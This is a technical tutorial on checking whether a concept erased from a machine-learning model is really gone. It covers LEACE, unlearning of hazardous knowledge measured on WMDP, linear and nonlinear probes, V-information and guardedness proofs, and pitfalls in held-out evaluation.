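# How to check that a concept erased from an AI model is really gone

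## What it means for a concept to be gone

Concept erasure is the removal of one specified piece of information from a machine-learning model, such as the gender of the person a text describes, or of a body of knowledge, such as the laboratory techniques behind a biological weapon. An employer may want a recruitment tool that cannot sort applicants by sex, and a company may want to release a language model that does not contain instructions for making weapons. Researchers also erase a concept to see how a model behaves without it. The verifier, who checks the result, must first decide what would count as success, because the word "erased" leaves this unclear.

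### Representations, weights and probes

A neural network is a calculation done in stages, called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them by multiplying and adding, and passes a new list to the next layer. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. The lists passed between layers, called activations, change with the input. A model's representation of an input is the list, or vector, that it computes for that input at a given layer. In BERT-base, a 2018 Google language model used in many erasure experiments, this vector has 768 entries.

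Nobody assigns meanings to those 768 positions, so finding out whether a representation carries a concept takes an experiment. The usual method is to train a probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict the concept from the vector. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the entries and compares it with a threshold. Because a flexible classifier can memorise its training set, the probe is scored on held-out data, which was used neither to fit the eraser nor to train the probe. Leakage is the amount by which the probe's score exceeds the chance level, the score of a predictor that ignores the vector.

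Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It slightly adjusts the existing weights and takes far less computation than training a new model from scratch. Developers use it to erase concepts, and verifiers use it to try to recover them.

### Two ways to erase

An eraser can be a function placed between two layers that changes the activation vectors passing through it and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) derives one that makes the average vector the same for every value of the concept while changing the vectors as little as possible. Once the averages are equal, no linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess. This condition is called guardedness, and here it holds only against linear probes.

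Much of the work on this kind of erasure uses the dataset introduced in *Bias in Bios* (2019). De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 short professional biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and trained classifiers to predict occupation from the text. To keep gender from influencing the predictions, they deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". They then drew a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations and trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. A model that used only which words occurred was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, where chance would give 50%. The text still contained words such as "husband", and many others that are slightly more common in biographies of one gender. In the full dataset, occupation also gives information about gender, since only 14.6% of the surgeons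 are women.

Cutting out one part of a biography doesn't remove gender from it, which is a good reason to try erasing gender from the representation instead. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT's vectors for these biographies, linear probes predicted gender no better than chance, and accuracy at naming the occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The other way to erase a concept is to change the model's weights, which is called unlearning. Unlearning leaves no separate part to remove, whereas anyone who has a model with an activation eraser can restore the original by leaving the eraser out.

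The standard case here is hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, assembled 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge, so that the test does not itself become a manual, and a score is only a proxy for the real hazard. The same paper introduced an unlearning method, CUT, which fine-tunes the model towards two goals at once:

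- On hazardous text, it pushes the activations at one layer in a fixed direction. The direction comes from subtracting the activations for a prompt that calls the model an expert in, say, bioterrorism from those for a prompt that calls it a novice.
- On ordinary encyclopaedia text, it penalises any departure from the original activations.

Zephyr-7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, scored 65.5% on the biosecurity questions before this treatment and 29.3% after it. Blind guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%. Later papers mostly test RMU, a close relative of CUT that pushes towards a random direction. Scoring new methods on both WMDP and MMLU remains common, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

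Every biography has a gender label that a probe can predict, but hazardous knowledge is a collection of facts, so a probe for it needs a definite target. Li and colleagues trained their probe to pick the correct answer to a four-choice question, using the activations the question produced. They used half the questions for training and held out the rest.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who reports a successful erasure may mean any of these:

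1. No probe can read the concept from a given representation.
2. The model does not use the concept.
3. The model's outputs do not show it.
4. Modest further training does not bring it back.

In an ideal case, the first claim would imply the next two. If no predictor could recover gender from a layer through which all later computation passes, nothing after that layer could depend on gender, including the output. But a verifier tries only some predictors, often only linear ones, and usually at only some layers. Under those limits, one claim can hold while another fails, and there is an example of this for every pair of claims.

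Image classifiers show most plainly that a concept can disappear from a model's output but remain readable in its representations. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used seven unlearning methods to remove one class, aeroplanes, from a network that sorts pictures into ten classes. Four of the resulting networks almost never answered "aeroplane" when shown one, and kept nearly all their accuracy on other pictures. Yet a new linear layer on top of their frozen representations identified between 70% and 83% of the aeroplanes. In the biographies, by contrast, linear probes could not find gender after LEACE, but the occupation classifier still recognised men and women at different rates within the same occupation. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Part of the explanation must be that LEACE equalises the averages for men and women over all biographies together, so the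 averages can still differ within one occupation.

A concept can also be readable in a layer where the model makes little use of it. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT one layer at a time and measured how well the model still filled in missing words. Linear probes detected part of speech best in the earlier layers, but erasing it there did little harm. Performance dropped most when it was erased at layer 11. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) makes the same distinction for image classifiers, between whether an attribute can still be recovered and whether a decision still depends on it.

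A model can use a concept without that use showing in its outputs, or at least in the statistic a verifier computes. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural network identified some occupations correctly about as often for women as for men, yet still gave weight to the word "women" in those biographies. Such weights are fairly indirect evidence that the network used gender, but the absence of a gap cannot establish that gender played no part.

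In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the erased facts, then tested them on other erased facts that nobody could infer from the first set. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. A model can therefore give poor answers on a subject while most of the knowledge remains easy to recover with further training.

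Further training may restore a concept even when probes can barely detect it. Linear probes on the CUT models did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that the method does more than hide the information. But *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that, for the related method RMU, training on unrelated data almost completely restored the original performance. The two results concern different variants, so the comparison is loose, but the second makes the probe result less reassuring.

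The last pair is use and relearning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. After up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, these models were still less proficient than an unfiltered one. But they answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. Filtering therefore removed the concept in the sense of stored facts, but not in the sense of the ability to work with such facts. No relearning test would have revealed that this ability remained.

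Each claim has its own test, and the tests ask for different degrees of access:

| Claim | Test | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| No probe can read the concept from a given representation | Train new probes on the representation and score them on held-out data | Activations |
| The model does not use the concept | Change the concept in the input, or remove it from the activations, and measure how far the outputs move | Outputs for the first version; activations, with the means to edit them, for the second |
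| The outputs do not show it | Behavioural test: put questions to the model, or compare its error rates between groups | Outputs |
| Modest further training does not bring it back | Relearning test: fine-tune on limited data, then repeat the behavioural test | Weights, or a service that fine-tunes on request |

The test of use is the least familiar of these. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a version that changed only the input text. They removed first names, swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he", and counted how many predicted occupations changed. The figure was 4.6% for the neural network and 12.2% for a simpler model that averaged word vectors.

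Which claim a verifier tests often depends on their access to the model. A verifier who can only send prompts to a company's server can test little beyond the outputs. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which a model passed one criterion for unlearning and failed another. They warn that a provider could publish only the favorable result.

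### Compared with what?

The chance level for a probe has to come from the data at hand. Suppose a probe guesses gender from erased vectors with 56% accuracy. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women, chance is 50%, so the leakage is six points. In the version of the biographies used in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), always guessing the more common gender is right 53.7% of the time, so the leakage is about two points.

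Multiple-choice accuracy can still mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on the biosecurity part of WMDP, so a model that knows no biology could score well above the 25% expected from random guessing. They discarded every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

Testers also need to measure the original model to see how much there was to remove. A score of 29.3% is evidence of erasure only when compared with the original 65.5%, because a weak model might have scored 29% without any erasure.

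A verifier needs a reference model trained without the target data, because neither comparison shows what real absence looks like. In the aeroplane experiment, Yong and colleagues retrained the network without any aeroplanes and put a new linear layer on its representations. That layer still identified 45% of aeroplanes, although chance with ten classes is about 10%, presumably because the features that separate birds, ships and lorries also help to identify aeroplanes. An unlearned network at 46% is therefore about where it should be on this test, even though it is far above chance. The networks at 70% and above fail by either standard. Retraining is practical for a small image classifier but very expensive for a large language model, so the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* are useful as references beyond that paper.

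Tests of whether a model uses a concept need a different control. Almost any interference with a network does some damage, so a rise in error after an erasure could have nothing to do with the concept erased. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues also removed randomly chosen directions, as many as they had removed to erase part of speech. In LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, the random removal left the prediction error at 0.69 bits per byte of text, while removing part of speech raised it to 1.73.

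### What the model can still do

An eraser that replaced every vector with zeros would pass nearly every test so far. Probes would do no better than chance and the outputs would show no trace of the concept, but everything else would be lost too. Something close to this happens in practice. UNSIR, one of the seven methods in the aeroplane experiment, cut accuracy on aeroplanes to 0%, but also cut accuracy on all the other classes from 98% to 28%. In the WMDP experiments, a rival method called LLMU did badly at both removing knowledge and preserving other abilities. It cut Zephyr's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00 and still left the biosecurity score at 59.5%.

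A report of erasure is nearly uninformative unless it includes a measure of what the model can still do. For the biographies, the natural measure is accuracy at naming the occupation, which can distinguish erasers that have the same measured leakage. On BERT's vectors, gender accuracy was about 56% with each of three erasers. The method of Simai and colleagues kept occupation accuracy at about 74%, while two versions of the previous best method kept it at 56% and 61%.

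Checking a language model takes more than one such measure. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) ask for three properties: innocence (the target knowledge is absent), specificity (other abilities survive) and seamlessness (the model still writes fluently when a prompt touches the erased subject). Li and colleagues reported that an automated attack could not extract hazardous answers from a CUT model after 2,500 optimisation steps, but the model produced gibberish instead, so it lacked seamlessness. Average scores can also hide losses in subjects close to the target. CUT barely changed the overall MMLU score but sharply lowered scores in virology and computer security, including on introductory material that nobody had meant to remove.

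A relearning test should also measure accuracy on the other classes. When fine-tuned on five pictures of aeroplanes, one of the unlearned networks passed 90% accuracy on that class within five rounds, far sooner than any reference model. By then its accuracy on everything else was 0%, as it would be if the network called every picture an aeroplane.

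## Guardedness: erasure relative to a family of predictors

A verifier can train only finitely many probes on an erased representation, but the claim that no probe can predict the concept covers infinitely many. Only a mathematical argument can rule out a whole family of predictors, and it has to start from an exact measure of how much the representation reveals about the concept.

### Information that a predictor can use

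The classical measure is mutual information. Let $X$ be the representation and $Z$ the concept label. The entropy of the label, $H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$, is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the representation. For gender in a set of biographies, it is 1 bit if half of them are about women and 0 if all of them are. The conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. Mutual information is the difference:

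$$I(X;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid X).$$

It is zero exactly when $X$ and $Z$ are independent, that is, when the representations have the same distribution for every value of the concept.

Mutual information does not measure how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have as much mutual information with the opponent's plans as the plain text would, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to someone with an ordinary computer. Mutual information is also hard to estimate from samples when the vectors have hundreds of entries.

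For these reasons Xu and colleagues restrict the predictor. Choose a family $\mathcal V$, such as all linear predictors, whose members take a representation and return a probability for each label. The penalty for each prediction is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct label, which is called the cross-entropy loss. A confident correct answer costs almost nothing, a fifty-fifty guess costs 1 bit, and a confident wrong answer costs a great deal. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid X)$ be the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Z)$ the lowest it can reach while ignoring the representation. The V-information is the amount by which access to the representation lowers the best loss the family can reach:

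$$H_{\mathcal V}(Z)-H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid X).$$

If the family contains every possible predictor, this quantity equals the mutual information. A smaller family gives the same value or a lower one, provided it includes every constant guess. Some later work, such as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), calls the quantity usable information.

A calculation on $X$ cannot increase its mutual information with the label, but it can increase V-information, as decryption does. A concept that no linear probe can find at one layer of a network may therefore be easy for a linear probe to find at the next.

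*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines guardedness as V-information below a small threshold $\varepsilon$. *LEACE* allows losses other than cross-entropy and sets the threshold at zero, so that no predictor in the family does better than the best constant guess. Under either definition, a claim that a concept is guarded is incomplete unless it specifies the family of predictors and the distribution of inputs used to compute the averages.

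A larger family makes the guarantee stronger but harder to check. Xu and colleagues proved that the error in estimating V-information from $N$ examples typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so halving it takes four times as much data. The error also grows with the flexibility of the family, so a verifier with a few thousand labelled examples can estimate linear leakage fairly well but can estimate leakage to a large neural network much less accurately.

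### Equal averages are enough, and necessary

For linear predictors, guardedness comes down to something anyone can check with arithmetic. Belrose and colleagues proved that these statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss is used.
- The average representation is the same for every value of the concept.
- Every entry of the representation has zero covariance with the label.

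A linear predictor computes scores $\eta(x)=b+Ax$, where $A$ holds the weights. A loss is convex if the loss on an average of several scores is never more than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex.

Suppose the averages are equal, and take any linear predictor. Jensen's inequality, which is the convexity property stated for averages in general, gives for the cases with label $z$

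$$\mathbb E\big[L(\eta(X),z)\mid Z=z\big]\;\ge\;L\big(\mathbb E[\eta(X)\mid Z=z],\,z\big).$$

Because the predictor is linear, its average score for label $z$ is the score of the average representation, $b+A\,\mathbb E[X\mid Z=z]$. By assumption, that average representation is $\mathbb E[X]$ for every label, so the right-hand side is the loss from giving every case the same score, $b+A\,\mathbb E[X]$. Averaging over the labels shows that the predictor does no better than this constant score, and therefore no better than the best constant score.

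Now suppose instead that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under cross-entropy. Take two labels, coded 0 and 1, and let $p$ be the share of ones. The best constant guess gives every case the probability $p$. If it is optimal, then no small change to the weights can lower the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero. Up to a constant factor, that slope is

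$$\mathbb E[(p-Z)X]=p\,\mathbb E[X]-\mathbb E[ZX]=-\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z),$$

so the covariance is zero. And since $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=p\,(\mathbb E[X\mid Z=1]-\mathbb E[X])$, zero covariance means that the cases labelled 1 have the same average as the whole population, and hence the same average as the cases labelled 0. With more than two labels the argument works label by label.

### The LEACE formula

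Many linear edits would make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mathbb E[X]).$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

1. **Whiten.** Subtract the overall average, then multiply by $W$, a matrix computed from the covariances among the entries of $X$. The data now vary equally in every direction, and no two directions are correlated.
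2. **Project.** $P$ keeps only the part of the vector that lies along directions in which the whitened data covary with the label. A concept with two values has just one such direction.
3. **Unwhiten.** $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result from $x$ removes that part and leaves the rest alone.

Whitening lets the eraser use correlations between entries. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with vectors of two entries. The first entry and the label are each $+1$ or $-1$, independently and at random, and the second entry is their sum. Only the second entry covaries with the label, so one way to erase the label is to set that entry to zero, which changes the vectors by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE instead replaces it with a copy of the first entry, which changes the vectors by only 1 because it keeps the part of the second entry that is unrelated to the label.

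The difference in the number of dimensions deleted is much larger in a real model. INLP, an earlier method, repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the directions it uses. After twenty rounds of removing part of speech, INLP had deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and linear probes still did better than guessing the most common tag. LEACE deleted 17, one fewer than the number of tags.

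### Equal averages in which population?

LEACE equalises averages over whatever data its user supplies, and a different mix of inputs can have different averages. A guarantee for the whole population can make a guarantee for its subgroups impossible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The hospital wants to share the representations so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

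Suppose an eraser made the average for images with a tube equal to the average for images without one within each diagnosis. The overall average for images with a tube would then be 88% the collapsed-lung average and 12% the average for other images. For images without a tube, the proportions would be 11% and 89%. These two mixtures can be equal only if the collapsed-lung average equals the average for other images, in which case no linear predictor could detect a collapsed lung. So if the task and the concept are associated, an eraser that keeps the task linearly readable cannot guard the concept both overall and within each diagnosis.

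LEACE guards the concept, here the presence of tubes, across all the images together. He and colleagues found that attackers could still detect tubes among images with the same diagnosis. They found the same kind of leakage in four general-purpose image models tested on 85 pairs of facial attributes. Their variant of LEACE instead guards the concept within each diagnosis, but allows the diagnosis itself to give some information about tubes.

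Gender and occupation are also associated, so the biographies have the same problem. Erasure cut the gap between men and women in the same occupation to 0.084, but the gap rose again to 0.158 when Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier to the erased vectors. This happened even though both the classifier and the guarantee were linear.

### Four points that no linear predictor can sort

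Linear guardedness can be exact while the concept remains perfectly readable. Take four equally likely points, and let the label be the sign of the product of their coordinates:

| Point | Product | Label | $x_1+x_2-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $1$ | $+$ | $1$ |
| $(-1,-1)$ | $1$ | $+$ | $-3$ |
| $(1,-1)$ | $-1$ | $-$ | $-1$ |
| $(-1,1)$ | $-1$ | $-$ | $-1$ |

The two points labelled $+$ average to $(0,0)$, and so do the two labelled $-$. By the theorem, the linear V-information is exactly zero. LEACE has nothing to remove, so it returns all four points unchanged. Yet multiplying a point's coordinates always gives its label, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for a two-valued label.

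The last column of the table shows that accuracy can still be above chance. A predictor that answers $+$ whenever $x_1+x_2-1$ is positive gets three of the four points right, which is 75% where guessing gets 50%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns convex losses and accuracy isn't one. The score $x_1+x_2-1$ is on the correct side of zero by 1 for three points and on the wrong side by 3 for the fourth. Under cross-entropy, that one confident mistake adds at least as much loss as the three correct answers remove. A logistic-regression probe, which minimises cross-entropy, would therefore predict 50% for each label and miss the more accurate line.

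Ravfogel and colleagues show that loss and accuracy can differ greatly when guardedness is only approximate. A predictor that always gives the correct label a probability just above one half has perfect accuracy, but its loss is almost the same as if it had guessed by coin toss. They therefore define a separate form of guardedness based on accuracy. A verifier who reports that a probe was "at chance" should say whether that means loss or accuracy.

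Quadratic erasure, which equalises the classes' covariances as well as their averages, would remove the four-point pattern. But it would miss the three-dimensional version, where the points are the eight corners of a cube and the label is the product of their three coordinates. Both classes already have the same averages and covariances, yet the product still determines the label. Adding more coordinates in the same way gives a counterexample for erasers of any fixed degree.

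### What independence adds

Full statistical independence rules out every pattern of this kind. It requires the vectors to have the same distribution for each value of the concept, while linear guardedness requires only the same average. Anything computed from independent vectors is also independent of the concept, so no predictor can beat the best constant guess in loss or accuracy, however much computing power it has.

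Even this guarantee assumes that the predictor has no other source of information. Suppose someone publishes only the first coordinate of each of the four points. It is $+1$ half the time under either label, so it is independent of the label. But a reader who already knows the second coordinate can multiply the two and recover the label. In an equivalent construction by He and colleagues, the known quantity is the label of the permitted task. In their hospital setting, a recipient may well know the diagnosis from its own records.

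### How much can survive perfect erasure

Independence is easy to achieve by erasing everything, so a useful theory has to say how much other information an eraser can keep. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, prove an upper limit. Write $X'$ for the erased vector. If $X'$ is independent of the concept, then

$$I(X';X)\le H(X\mid Z).$$

The proof starts from an identity that holds for any three quantities:

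$$I(X';X)=I(X';Z)+I(X';X\mid Z)-I(X';Z\mid X).$$

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The last term is also zero, because the eraser takes only $X$ as input, so its output has no information about the concept that $X$ lacks. The remaining term is the information $X'$ carries about $X$ among inputs with the same concept value, which cannot exceed the uncertainty about $X$ among those inputs.

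If the original vector fully determines the concept, then $H(X\mid Z)=H(X)-H(Z)$, so the unavoidable loss under this limit is the entropy of the concept, $H(Z)$. For gender in a balanced sample that is 1 bit, which seems small compared with the information 768 numbers can hold.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues then ask when an eraser can reach the limit. They assume that there are finitely many possible vectors, more of them than there are concept values, and that no vector occurs in two groups. Under these assumptions, some information can always survive perfect erasure. To keep the maximum, they require every group to have the same number of possible vectors, with the same set of probabilities. The eraser can then pair each vector from the men's group with an equally likely one from the women's group and send both to the same output. When the groups don't match in this way, their method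 sends some vectors to outputs chosen at random. It still erases the concept perfectly but keeps less information than the limit, which they conclude can't be reached in this case.

That conclusion is right for erasers that always give the same output for the same input, but too strong for randomised ones. Suppose the men's group has two equally likely vectors, while the women's group has one with probability 90% and another with 10%. An eraser with three outputs can handle this:

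| Original vector | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, first (50%) | always | never | never |
| Men, second (50%) | never | 4 times in 5 | 1 time in 5 |
| Women, common (90%) | 5 times in 9 | 4 times in 9 | never |
| Women, rare (10%) | never | never | always |

Both groups now produce the three outputs in the proportions 50:40:10, so the output gives no information about gender. Anyone who knows both the output and the gender can work out the original vector exactly, which is the condition for reaching the limit. Simai and colleagues build their eraser around the same condition. They train a second network to reconstruct the original vector from the erased vector and the concept label, while a penalty pushes the erased vector towards independence from the concept.

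An eraser can reach the limit without keeping useful information. Imagine four equally likely vectors, for a male surgeon, a male nurse, a female surgeon and a female nurse. One eraser maps both surgeons to one output and both nurses to another, which removes gender and leaves occupation readable. A second eraser maps the male surgeon and the female nurse to one output, and the male nurse and the female surgeon to another. Both erasers remove gender perfectly and retain 1 bit about the original vector, but reading occupation from the second eraser's output requires already knowing the gender.

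If occupation and gender are associated, as they are in the biographies, no pairing can preserve occupation completely, because an output that always revealed occupation would also give information about gender. Simai and colleagues avoid this conflict in their proofs by assuming that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept, which they call an idealised assumption.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove a concept gradually and track how much useful information is lost along the way. The loss is smaller for representations from more capable models, which keep different concepts better separated. On vectors from LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, Simai and colleagues kept occupation accuracy at about 81%, but a probe still predicted gender with about 63% accuracy, some nine points better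 than always guessing the more common gender.

Even if a perfect eraser provably exists, it can be hard to build. The method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues requires the probability of each vector within each group. On artificial three-dimensional data, a neural probe found no trace of the concept after this method was applied, but it found a good deal after LEACE. For real text embeddings, with up to 3,072 entries, they had to estimate the probabilities from samples. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly protect a concept against all nonlinear predictors without wrecking the representation, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case the representation could hold the concept in encrypted form, and they suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. The existence proof is compatible with this conjecture because it assumes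 detailed knowledge of the data, which Belrose and colleagues believe is usually missing.

### Do networks make linear guardedness enough?

A defender of linear erasure can argue that the four-point pattern has little practical relevance. *LEACE* cites research that describes networks as encoding features along straight directions, and suggests that nonlinear methods may therefore be unnecessary. Its experiments give this some support by showing that networks depend on linearly encoded information. When Belrose and colleagues erased linear information about part of speech throughout Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, the prediction error rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, which is worse than the 2.66 expected from predicting with word frequencies alone.

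Linear guardedness is enough, though, only if networks encode the concept linearly and in no other way. A large rise in error after erasure shows that the erased part mattered, but other information about the concept may remain. Ravfogel and colleagues, for example, used a very small classifier to recover gender almost completely from linearly erased BERT vectors. Training could make the problem worse, because a model trained under a linear constraint might learn to encode the concept nonlinearly, a possibility that Belrose and colleagues leave open.

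The layers after the eraser are also nonlinear, and two standard network units are enough to separate the labels in the four-point pattern. The quantity $|x_1+x_2|$ is 2 for the points labelled $+$ and 0 for those labelled $-$. To compute it, one unit outputs the sum when it is positive, and the other outputs the sum with its sign flipped when it is negative.

Linear guardedness is a reasonable standard when a linear model will use the vectors, as when a hospital shares representations with partners who fit only logistic regressions. For an eraser inside a network, Belrose and colleagues' argument requires the family of predictors to be expressive enough relative to the model. BERT-base has twelve layers, so an eraser placed after the sixth would have to guard the concept against anything the remaining six nonlinear layers can compute.

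## Linear probes on held-out data

Linear guardedness concerns averages over a whole population, but an eraser uses averages estimated from a sample. The averages in new data will differ slightly from these estimates, so some linear signal about the concept usually survives. A linear probe on held-out data measures how much of that signal remains.

### The procedure

1. Divide the labelled examples into three parts. Keep all examples from one person in the same part, or the probe may recognise people it met in training.
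2. Fit the eraser on the first part and then leave it unchanged.
3. Apply the eraser to the second part and train a new probe on the result. If the probe has settings to tune, hold back some of this part for tuning.
4. Apply the eraser to the third part and score the probe there.
5. Repeat with different random seeds, which change the splits and the probe's starting point, and report the average and the spread.

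A verifier who receives a finished eraser starts at step 3, with data that the eraser's builder did not use.

Three scores are worth reporting, each with its own chance level:

| Score | Meaning | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of labels the probe gets right | Share of the most common label |
| Cross-entropy | Average of $-\log_2$ of the probability given to the correct label | Entropy of the label |
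| AUROC | Probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random example without it | 0.5 |

For gender in the biographies that Simai and colleagues used, chance is 53.7% for accuracy and 0.996 bits for cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the score that the theorem about equal averages covers. AUROC is most useful when the concept is rare. Only 7.4% of the hospital X-rays in the previous section show a chest tube, so always answering "no tube" is 92.6% accurate. A probe could rank most tube images above the rest and still be no more accurate than that.

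### Why LEACE passes on its own data

On the data used to fit LEACE, the class averages are equal, so a fully trained logistic-regression probe gives every example the same score and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. He et al. found this for all 85 pairs of facial attributes in all four image models. This result is a check on the code and is not evidence about leakage. On faces of people who were in neither the eraser's nor the probe's training data, linear probes reached an average AUROC between 0.538 and 0.554.

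A linear probe used to check erasure code can miss traces of the concept left by rounding. In *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, Sharma and Khattar (2026) applied LEACE to 512-entry vectors from an image classifier, where the concept was which of two classes a picture belonged to. When they used single precision, which stores about seven significant digits, a linear probe trained in small steps scored about 51%, as it should after erasure. But a linear probe computed directly from a formula scored between 83% and 96% on the same vectors, because the formula could amplify the trace left by rounding, however faint. In double precision, the second probe also scored about 51%. Sharma and Khattar therefore recommend fitting erasers in double precision and testing them with the directly computed probe.

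Precision does not cure the sampling problem. With the double-precision eraser, linear probes still scored between 58.5% and 59.8% on held-out pictures. The reason is that the eraser deletes an estimated direction. Suppose the vectors are whitened, so that each class varies by about one unit in every direction. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the two class averages and $\hat\delta=\delta+\xi$ the estimate from the fitting sample, where $\xi$ is sampling error. Deleting the direction of $\hat\delta$ removes all of $\hat\delta$, but it leaves the part of $-\xi$ that lies in other directions. For vectors with $d$ entries, $n$ fitting examples and a share $p$ of examples with the concept, He and colleagues estimate the squared length of this remainder as

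$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

The formula depends on the number of fitting examples per entry, not on the strength of the original signal, provided that signal was large compared with the error.

In Sharma and Khattar's main experiments, the eraser was fitted on 4,000 balanced examples with 512 entries each. The formula gives a remainder about 0.71 units long, and a probe given its exact direction would be right about 64% of the time. A real probe has to estimate that direction too. If it trains on another 4,000 examples, a similar rough calculation gives an accuracy of about 60%, which is close to the observed figures if the held-out test used the same sizes. With 400 examples, the probe would reach 54% at best. A verifier with little training data will therefore understate the leakage, and an eraser's builder can reduce the leakage itself by collecting more data.

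### A score below chance

A common mistake is to fit the eraser on all the data and split afterwards. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the data goes to train the probe and the rest to test it, with the same share of each class in both parts. Let $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{test}}$ be the differences between the class averages in each part. The eraser has made the overall difference zero, so

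$$f\,\Delta_{\text{train}}+(1-f)\,\Delta_{\text{test}}=0,\qquad \Delta_{\text{test}}=-\frac{f}{1-f}\,\Delta_{\text{train}}.$$

With an 80:20 split, the difference in the test set is four times as large as the difference in the training set and points in the opposite direction.

A probe with weights $w$ can beat a constant guess on its training data only if it gives the examples labelled 1 a higher average score, so $w\cdot\Delta_{\text{train}}>0$. This follows from Jensen's inequality, as in the proof that equal averages are enough. Then $w\cdot\Delta_{\text{test}}<0$, so the examples labelled 1 get a lower average score in the test data. By the same inequality, the probe's cross-entropy there is no better than that of the best constant guess. Its accuracy and AUROC will usually be below chance, sometimes far below. For 10,000 balanced examples with 768 entries each, no real leakage and an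 80:20 split, a rough calculation gives an accuracy of 29%.

Brain-imaging researchers encountered this problem before it came up in concept erasure. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. The measurement is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial, whatever the condition. A comes first in two runs and second in the other two, so both conditions average 15. If a run in which A came first is held out, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the remaining three, so a classifier learns to label high values as A. In the held-out run A is 10 and B is 20, so the classifier mislabels both. The same happens whichever run is held out, so the accuracy is 0%.

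The same thing happens with real data. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from brain scans after removing the effect of brain size, which differs between men and women on average. When they removed it from the whole dataset, predictions were worse than expected, and in some scenarios significantly below chance. The bias disappeared when they instead removed it separately within each round of training and testing. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* recommends estimating the effect on the training data only, then removing it from both the training and test data.

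Other overlaps between the eraser's data and the probe's are harder to notice, because the score they produce looks like success:

| Data used to fit LEACE | Result of the linear probe |
|---|---|
| The probe's training part | Chance, whatever the leakage, because the probe finds nothing to learn |
| The probe's test part | About chance, because the class averages there are equal |
| Both parts | Usually below chance |
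| Neither part | An estimate of leakage in new data |

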